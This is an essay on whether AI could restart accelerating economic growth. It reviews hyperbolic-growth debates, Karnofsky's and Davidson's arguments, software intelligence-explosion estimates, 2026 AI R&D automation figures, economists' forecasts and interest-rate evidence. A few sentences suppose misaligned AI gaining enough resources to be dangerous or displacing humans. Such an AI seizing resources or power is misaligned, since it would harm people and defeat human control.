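In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) looked at several sets of historical data, including recent archeological estimates, and found very little support for a hyperbolic growth trend from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single jump in the growth rate explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

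His most damaging finding is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had considered that a theory might have influenced whoever made the estimates, but he thought any such theory was different from his own and would have worked against his result. This reasonably answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

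The early acceleration in Kremer's table depends heavily on his estimate that there were 170 million people in the year 1. With that estimate, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073% a year between then and 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If there were 255 million people in the year 1, the two rates would be about 0.042% and 0.047%. If there were 340 million, growth would have slowed down.

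In comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, but he still preferred a model of continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with several separate phases ought to fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more numbers to adjust. Yet three constant-rate phases fit the acceleration since 1500, when the data are best, very poorly. He also distrusted population estimates from radiocarbon dates, because people leave behind different kinds of remains when their way of life changes.

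Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of $B$. Garfinkel's hypothesis was that growth is proportional to the size of the economy, which means $B = 1$, Kremer's value. But any $B$ above zero eventually leads to infinity, so rejecting $B = 1$ doesn't reject hyperbolic growth. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but the unreliable ancient data make it hard to show that $B$ was above zero either. He conceded that growth may well have sped up in separate episodes, and said he'd put significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past.

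In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years at his fitted rate. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, and was hyperbolic only from around 1700. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in 2030, but Yakovenko concludes that this period of growth is over. His findings support Garfinkel's doubts about a single ancient trend, but they don't show a sudden jump.

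### Growth in separate phases

World economic history may have been a series of phases, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than one smooth acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, a parameter for each transition sets how abruptly the new phase takes over from the old one.

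| Phase | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which has since failed because it reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model had more adjustable parameters, though, and Roodman complains that neither Hanson nor most other writers on the subject specify how to measure which model fits better.

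Each phase grew more than 100 times faster than the one before. If another follows the same pattern, Hanson calculates, the economy would double every one to three weeks. But the pattern is based on a few transitions, one of which involves the growth of animal brains. Going by how much the economy grew during earlier phases, the next one should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. World growth has also fallen far short of the more than 11% a year implied by the industrial phase's expected doubling time of 6.3 years. In the abstract of the finished paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster phase within a century.

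In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that if Hanson is right about the shape of history, he would have to replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic speedup this century. He admits there is no strong reason to expect future phases to follow a regular pattern. Whichever of them is right, he thinks, the record shows that growth rates can change enormously, which is enough to answer people who dismiss explosive growth because it would break with the steady growth we are used to.

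This is a good answer to someone who thinks explosive growth is impossible, but a weaker reason to expect it. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to a hyperbola is messier than Hanson's neat series, with growth varying widely within each era but never rising above a rough ceiling. A history like that would show that growth can jump, but would give hardly any information about when it will jump again.

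### The case for stagnation

The last 60 years also fit a simpler account, in which growth has already peaked. *Hyperbolic growth* includes an argument that the world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by about 3.5%. On a hyperbolic path, each doubling should have made growth faster. Roodman responds to this sort of argument by saying that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, but he doesn't know whether this one is permanent.

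The economist Charles Jones offered a reason to think it could be. Kremer gives the equation that Jones proposed in 1992, where $A$ is the level of technology, $p$ is population, $g$ is how productive each person is at research, and $\phi$ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gpA^{\phi}$$

The growth rate of technology is therefore $gp/A^{1-\phi}$. If $\phi$ is less than 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so the same number of people produce a smaller percentage improvement. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. In them, technology can grow at a steady rate only if population keeps growing, and that rate is the population growth rate divided by $1 - \phi$. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year.

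If population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and if population shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when population begins to fall by 1% a year, and $\phi$ is 0.5. The equation then implies that technology will never be more than 2.25 times as good as it was at the start. Living standards would keep rising, but eventually too slowly to notice, and the economy as a whole would shrink along with the population.

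Countries can put this off by moving a larger share of their people into research or educating more of those who never got the chance. The equation doesn't include these options because it treats the number of people as the number of inventors. Roodman points out that although improving computer chips costs more and more, the world can also afford to invest more than ever. These measures can raise growth for a long time, but the share of people doing research can't go above 100%.

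Having many ideas left to discover doesn't help much either. Naudé quotes the economist Paul Romer's calculation that there are more ways to combine ten chemical elements than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. Jones's equation assumes only that each improvement takes more work than the last, not that ideas run out.

Yet Jones's equation also allows explosive growth. Kremer shows that if better technology still leads to more people, growth accelerates even when ideas are getting harder to find. If land accounts for a third of production and $\phi$ is zero, the population growth rate is proportional to population to the power of two-thirds, so growth is still hyperbolic. The same equation produces stagnation once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children. The outcome depends on whether greater output brings more minds to work on new ideas, which is why Karnofsky's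 argument needs AI that can do research.

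## How AI could restart accelerating growth

Karnofsky's first illustration of how the loop could restart is a machine from a comic strip that copies people.

### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrows a machine from *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an identical copy of anyone who walks in. In his version, people can make as many copies as they like, each copy costs something, and a copy can start from the person's present state of mind or an earlier one. Copies of adults are adults from the start, so nobody has to raise them.

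Some people are so hard to replace that many others spend their careers saving those people's time. One of Karnofsky's examples is the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a 2020 Nobel Prize for co-inventing CRISPR gene editing. With a Duplicator, some copies of her could run the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could become physicists or chemists and work with her.

This would make the economy more productive, but Karnofsky expects a much larger effect from restarting the loop of ideas, output and people. Children take years of their parents' time and many more years to grow up, whereas a copy only costs money, so a richer economy could again turn its wealth into more people.

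In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of output, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the number of people, output grows by 15.5% in the first year, 21% in the fifth and 38% in the tenth, and more than doubles in the fifteenth. Without copying, output would grow by 5% every year.

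This example assumes that ideas never get harder to find, but in another of his examples they do. Two people grow two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest, which makes eight units, enough for eight people. Each of those eight has an idea that raises the harvest by only half, but together their ideas raise it to 205 units. The loop can continue even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of people grows fast enough to make up for it.

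PASTA would take the Duplicator's place in this argument. An AI system that can do a researcher's work is a program, so anyone with enough chips can run another copy. More output lets people buy more chips and run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. The AIs don't have to be conscious or resemble people in any other way.

But the comparison is inexact, because a copied person can do any job the original could, including laying bricks, while Karnofsky defines PASTA only by its ability to do research. Someone still has to build the factories that turn PASTA's inventions into goods.

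### Labor that an economy can buy

Davidson examined what happens in economists' own growth models if machines can do people's work. Most such models calculate output from labor, capital (machines, buildings and so on) and technology. In a common version, with $L$ for labor, $K$ for capital and $A$ for technology,

$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

Doubling capital alone multiplies output by $2^{1/3}$, a 26% increase. Doubling it again adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which makes people more productive until nobody is left to use another one. Investment can't keep growth going by itself because it can't add more people.

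He then imagines that Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can, for less money. Total labor is now human labor plus robot labor, and the economy can increase it by buying more robots. Once robots do nearly all the work, doubling the number of machines and robots doubles output, which can pay for doubling them again, so the economy would keep growing even without new inventions.

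New inventions would make the robot economy grow faster and faster. In today's economy, a one-time improvement in technology makes people richer but has no lasting effect on the growth rate. In the robot economy, the same improvement lets each robot produce more, including more robots, so it raises the growth rate permanently. Davidson finds that growth can therefore explode even in models that simply assume technology improves at a steady pace.

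The strongest reason to expect stagnation was that ideas get harder to find. But in Charles Jones's equation, technology improves faster when the research workforce grows faster. With $\phi$ at 0.5, as before, an AI workforce that grows by 20% a year improves technology by 40% a year. If $\phi$ is −2, so that ideas get harder to find much more quickly, the same workforce still improves technology by almost 7% a year. Better technology would also make the AI workforce grow faster, whereas it no longer makes human populations grow faster.

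Davidson thinks the historical acceleration of growth probably ended because birth rates fell, rather than because ideas got harder to find. Several models imply that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did. They also imply that the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. He still thinks it is reasonable to be unsure.

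Many of the models don't need robots that can perfectly replace people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can stand in for labor. If it is above 1, enough capital can completely replace any worker, though the amount needed may be very large. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers limits output however many machines there are. In many of the models Davidson studied, growth explodes only if AI raises the elasticity above 1.

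Davidson thinks explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including making goods and services, doing research, and putting new technology to use. This is a much more demanding standard than PASTA, which covers only the research. PASTA might well invent robots that could do the rest, but designing a robot is a small part of replacing the world's workforce with robots, so Karnofsky's argument also depends on the robots being built and put to work on a large scale.

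Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30, as he explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), his shorter account of the study. In the longer report, he puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause such growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that growth then explodes at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of 10% for the chance of explosive growth this century, and elsewhere in the report he puts his actual estimate at about 30%.

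Davidson, then, is far from certain that growth would explode even if AI could replace human workers. Karnofsky's chain of probabilities has no separate step for this doubt, so his estimate of how likely transformative AI is to displace humans has to allow for the possibility that the AI arrives, growth stays moderate, and nothing else, such as misaligned AI, displaces humans.

### A loop inside software

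Robots and factories take time to build, but AI developers may be able to improve their software faster. Better software lets the chips they already own do more research, which can improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Whether he was right depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

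Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays fixed. Let $S$ be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work each chip can do. When $S$ doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. If $p$ is the return to research effort, the doubled effort multiplies the growth rate of $S$ by $2^p$. But the easier improvements are now used up, which divides the growth rate by $2^d$, where $d$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Put together, with $c$ as a constant, the growth rate is

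$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{p-d}$$

Software progress accelerates if $p$ is greater than $d$, or equivalently if $r = p/d$ is greater than 1. The table shows how much this matters when $d$ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 23% longer | 39 months | 15 years |
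| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 forever, efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than four years, so some factor missing from the equation would have to slow progress before then. If $r$ stayed at 0.7, the software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

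Researchers can estimate $r$ from the years when people did the research, without waiting for AI to do all of it. While software improves at a steady rate, the effect of growing research effort must cancel out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. This means $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so they can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

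Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report estimates for language models, computer vision, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on research inputs and results are too poor for such estimates to settle the question.

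Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, made their own rough estimate of $r$ in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They started from an earlier finding that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. They assumed that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers and computing capacity have both grown at about that rate. This makes $r$ about 1, which is the threshold.

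Cunningham and colleagues also list a study that finds software for training small models improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, and another that finds a factor of 10 a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, these would put $r$ at about 0.4 and 2.1, so an estimate of 1 rules out neither an explosion nor a slowdown.

### Tasks that stay slow

The simple equation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That assumption fails if some part of research can't go any faster, which is the main objection to an explosion.

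Davidson discusses a 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which tasks that are essential to the economy but hard to improve limit the growth of everything else. In the model, growth can't explode if even one essential task can't be automated. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth for a while, but keeping it high takes either full automation or a constant stream of newly automated tasks.

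Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking 10 times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before. If AI does it 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5% as long, and faster thinking alone can never make the project more than twice as fast.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls this the weakest point in his series. He asks what happens if AI can automate only 99% of what science needs. Perhaps AIs could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get permission from regulators. He accepts that the remaining 1% might slow progress enough to make growth dramatically lower. He also points out that experts who forecast AI able to do every task better than people may be picturing something slightly weaker, or AI that has the ability but that people don't trust. Even a small gap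 like this could greatly change the outcome.

If AI can do 99% of research tasks, the speedup depends on how long the other 1% take. If they take up 1% of research time, research could go up to 100 times faster, and a century of progress could take as little as a year. But a clinical trial might be one task out of a hundred and still take most of the years needed to develop a drug. The share of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much faster science would go.

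Karnofsky replies that AI doesn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the development of better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Together they could produce an explosion in energy, materials and computing power. That could give misaligned AI enough resources to be dangerous, or lead to digital people if AIs could also learn enough neuroscience from simulated experiments.

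Karnofsky's shorter list avoids some obstacles, such as nurses, teachers and customers who prefer to deal with a person, but it does less about the physical ones. Engineers still have to build a new solar panel to find out how long it lasts, and someone has to dig the mine. He admits he hasn't explained how to automate each of these activities or do without the waiting. He expects further study to support him, partly because of many conversations in which he judged how well informed people were, though he grants that this is less reliable than a detailed account.

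Davidson lists similar obstacles, including regulation, the mining and transport of materials, physical experiments, and the time people need to adjust. He has several reasons to think growth of 30% a year is still possible:

- Removing the obstacles would be enormously profitable, and it would be enough for one country to do it.
- Large economies have already grown by 10% a year, and people manage businesses that grow by 30%.
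- AI workers could run much faster than human workers.
- Biological populations can grow by more than 30% a year.

The business comparison is weak, because a company that grows by 30% a year can hire workers and buy supplies from a much larger economy that grows much more slowly. As Davidson notes, the countries that grew by 10% a year were catching up, so they could use technology that others had already invented. Profit is a better reason to expect fast growth, at least where the obstacles are regulation and habit, which people can change if enough money is at stake, but money does less to shorten an experiment that takes years.

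Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, though he says he has spent very little time on the question. Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the 2017 model, reviewed Davidson's report and found it balanced.

A software-only loop doesn't need mines or factories, but researchers still have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets half as much computing for experiments. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results were inconclusive.

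Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more experiments and AI progress could keep accelerating.

This works if researchers can test their ideas on small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that it may not work, since algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. In an extreme case they describe, capability is $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. Once $A$ is greater than $T$, better algorithms don't increase capability until developers get more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have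 more chips each year, and that they might have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed.

Getting more chips takes money, electricity and permission. Sales of better AI can pay for some of the chips, which creates another feedback loop, but a slower one than a software-only loop. Local opposition can also delay it. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

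Any acceleration in software progress could also be brief. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress may then depend on parts of the work where AI helps less, such as finding a fundamentally better design. Some researchers think most of the improvement credited to algorithms has come from better training data, which may be harder to produce quickly.

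Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing faster code or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at these tasks but remains mediocre at most other work, so the wider economy changes little. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but the AI wouldn't be PASTA, which has to do biology and engineering as well as it does programming. Very capable narrow systems might discover methods that make AI better at everything, but the software equation doesn't guarantee that they will.

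### Measurements from 2026

When Karnofsky and Davidson wrote in 2021, part of this argument was about machines that did not yet exist. AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, and some publish figures on that use.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

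Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It reached AL3 or above for more than 90% of the work, but didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic also said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. These agents are copies in Karnofsky's sense, and their number is limited by chips instead of by the supply of trained people.

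Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. A research group could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and still not move much faster if it spends most of its time waiting for the same experiments.

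The evidence on speed comes mostly from surveys. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. They also report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

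Cunningham and colleagues used the figure of 4 to check whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In Epoch's data, training with about 2.7 times as much computation raises a model's score by around 6.5 points, and they assumed that the same gain in software efficiency has the same effect. If $r$ is 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is the point where research effort grows by the same factor as software efficiency, which requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about $1/6.5$, or 15%.

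Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in productivity from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has since quadrupled, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, because $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. On this basis they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

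The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year and $r$ is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But this requires both the highest estimate of software progress and the fourfold productivity gain to be correct. If AI has only doubled productivity over the same 16 points, each point is worth about 4%, which is below even the 7% threshold.

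The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first 10 points and then reached 4 times its starting level over the last 6, each of those last points would be worth about 21%, well above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, and say their calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

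Falling short of the threshold doesn't mean that AI progress will slow down soon, because companies are still adding chips and staff. The calculation is about whether progress would speed up without these additions. It also describes research in which people still do much of the work and can delay the rest. With PASTA, people would no longer do that work or delay the rest, so a weak loop in 2026 is only limited evidence about what would happen after full automation, though research would still need experiments.

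AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they use to train each model and how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and AI labor. The best test of the bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, but that would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

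## Economists' long-range projections against explosive growth

Official forecasters expect growth to slow in the coming decades, even with help from AI. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan forecasting agency, projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that the US economy will grow by 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Its 30-year projection is lower still, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the national debt. By contrast, the Trump administration expects 3.0% a year, according to the think tank AEI.

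Few projections go as far as 2100. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) projected world growth to that year in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, using a survey of experts and a statistical model of past growth. Their standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points around the median, which they considered much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts had allowed for.

| Projection | Made in | Covers | Growth per year |
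|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, ten-year | 2026 | US, 2027–2036 | 1.8% |
| CBO, 30-year | 2026 | US, to the mid-2050s | 1.7% on average, 1.5% at the end |
| Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus | 2018 | World output per person, 2010–2100 | 2.1% (median) |

World output would multiply by 1.8 over 30 years if it grew 2% a year, and by about 2,600 if it grew 30% a year. At the higher rate, the world would by then produce in three hours and twenty minutes what it now produces in a year.

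The CBO treats AI as a useful but ordinary technology. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an aging population holds back the supply of workers. It expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). That works out to 0.1 percentage points a year, the amount the think tank Third Way says the CBO adds to growth in total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital).

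In these projections a shortage of workers still limits the economy, whereas Karnofsky expects AI to end the shortage. The CBO projects the effects of a technology that helps workers and doesn't examine whether AI could end the shortage. A statistical model of past growth can't include a kind of labor that didn't exist in the past. These forecasts are good evidence about what happens if AI resembles earlier technologies, but they do little to show that it resembles them.

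### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made a more direct estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is a multiplication:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If a company spends 10% of its budget on paperwork and AI cuts the cost of paperwork by half, the company saves 5% of its budget. Acemoglu does the same calculation for the whole economy. He starts with an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He assumes it will be profitable within ten years to use AI for a little under a quarter of those, which leaves about 4.6% of tasks.

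Acemoglu bases the cost saving on experiments in which AI reduced labor costs by about 27%. Labor is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is around 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give his result as 0.07 percentage points a year and describe it as the most skeptical view in the field.

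The answer depends heavily on the inputs, which describe AI as it was in about 2023. If companies used AI for all of the 20%, the gain would be 3% over ten years, and if the saving were also twice as large, it would be 6%. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Acemoglu's conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains," which he based on what current models are meant to do.

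But no choice of inputs to Acemoglu's calculation can produce explosive growth that lasts. If AI halved the cost of every task in the economy, output could double, which is about 7% growth a year for a decade, and then the effect would end. Growth can keep accelerating only if AI does research or builds more AI workers, and the calculation leaves out both, as well as new products. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a reasonable answer to what chatbots would do for the economy in ten years, which is a different question from Karnofsky's.

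Some other estimates are much higher. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker over ten years, in countries where it affects many jobs. The top of that range is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* cited research estimating the gain at 0.9 points. But a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model is close to the CBO's, with output 1.5% higher in 2035 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

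Karger and colleagues also describe work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year but expect them to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. So even the task-based estimates that differ most from Acemoglu's do not project explosive growth.

Yeni Safak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 that Anthropic's economists published in September 2026. If AI takes over 4% of tasks, output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. If it takes over about half of white-collar tasks, output is 8.3% higher. If it can do virtually all tasks by itself, output is 32% higher and the economy grows by as much as 15% a year.

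These are scenarios, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing that its products will be important. The figures leave out robotics advances that could automate manual labor, so they might be too low if those advances happen. Even so, the fastest growth in the most extreme scenario is half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

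Critics of explosive growth often doubt that AI will become capable enough to cause it. Karger's team separated that doubt from doubts about the economics by asking participants to assume that such AI exists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

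The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human does today. The researchers told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might still delay its use.

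This rapid-progress scenario is close to PASTA with robots added. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, and the median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050 if it happened. Across all the expert groups, the growth figure was about 4%. Without assuming rapid progress, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected 2.5%.

| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Output after 30 years |
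|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | CBO's 30-year average | 1.7 times |
| 2.5% | Median forecast in every group | 2.1 times |
| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid progress | 2.8 times |
| 7% | Top of economists' 80% range, rapid progress | 7.6 times |
| 15% | Anthropic's extreme scenario, if it lasted | 66 times |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2,600 times |

Economists' 80% range for growth when AI can do most of what people do runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, which implies about a 10% chance of growth above 7% if the remaining probability is split evenly. Experts' disagreement about the long run comes mostly from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about how fast AI will improve. Better evidence about when PASTA will arrive therefore wouldn't settle the argument, because many economists could accept Karnofsky's dates and still reject his productivity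 explosion.

The economists' written reasons for doubting explosive growth include the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an aging population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Several said no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. That is true, but no developed country has been able to buy machines that can replace workers across the economy. An aging population matters much less if robots can work in any factory.

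Delays and construction times are better reasons, and they fit the bottleneck models. The scenario also says only that AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and the remaining few could matter a great deal. So the economists surveyed may reject explosive growth, or they may only think the scenario falls short of what would cause it.

Some researchers give much higher odds. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labor. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, and given its own views, it had little reason to want the results.

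### What interest rates imply

Financial markets provide a test that doesn't depend on what economists say. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that either expectation should raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), because borrowers would have to offer lenders more.

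A common equation for the real interest rate $r$ is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth rate of their consumption, $\gamma$ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer, and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1, then 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five percentage points to either rate.

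In the original version of the argument, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or markets are badly wrong about it, in which case investors who know better could profit.

Rates have stayed far below double digits since. The CBO expects ten-year Treasury bonds to yield 4.1% in 2026 and 4.4% from 2031 (CRFB 2026). Subtracting the CBO's long-run inflation assumption of 2% leaves a real rate of 2.1% to 2.4%. The CBO expects rates to stay above their average for the past decade because of larger federal debt and somewhat faster productivity growth.

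This is strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion, but much weaker evidence that they think one is impossible. Suppose investors believe there is a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% 20 years from now. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 11 times richer than they would otherwise have been, so if $\gamma$ is 1, an extra dollar would be worth only an eleventh as much to them. A 30-year bond pays the same dollars either way, so the 10% chance makes the bond about 9% less valuable today. Spread over 30 years, this raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

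On the same assumptions, a 30% chance raises the rate by about 1.1 percentage points, and certainty raises it by about 8. Extra government debt could easily cause or hide a change of one point. So today's rates are hard to reconcile with near-certainty of explosive growth by the 2040s, but they are compatible with odds like those Davidson gives for this century.

A reply published in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that economic growth can mean either more of what people already buy or things that no money could buy before. If AI might produce a cure for aging, a dollar could be worth more after AI arrives than it is now, so people would want to save more and interest rates might fall.

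The argument from extinction is weaker than the argument from growth. Someone who thinks humanity will probably die out still needs money in the futures where it survives, and might reasonably plan for those. Most people and banks would also be averse to running up debts on the assumption that the world will end.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supports Chow's team. He assumes that AI will take over employees' work, and that the income will go to households according to their wealth when AI arrives. In his model, people therefore compete to be wealthy by that date, which raises interest rates substantially in the years before. If he is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

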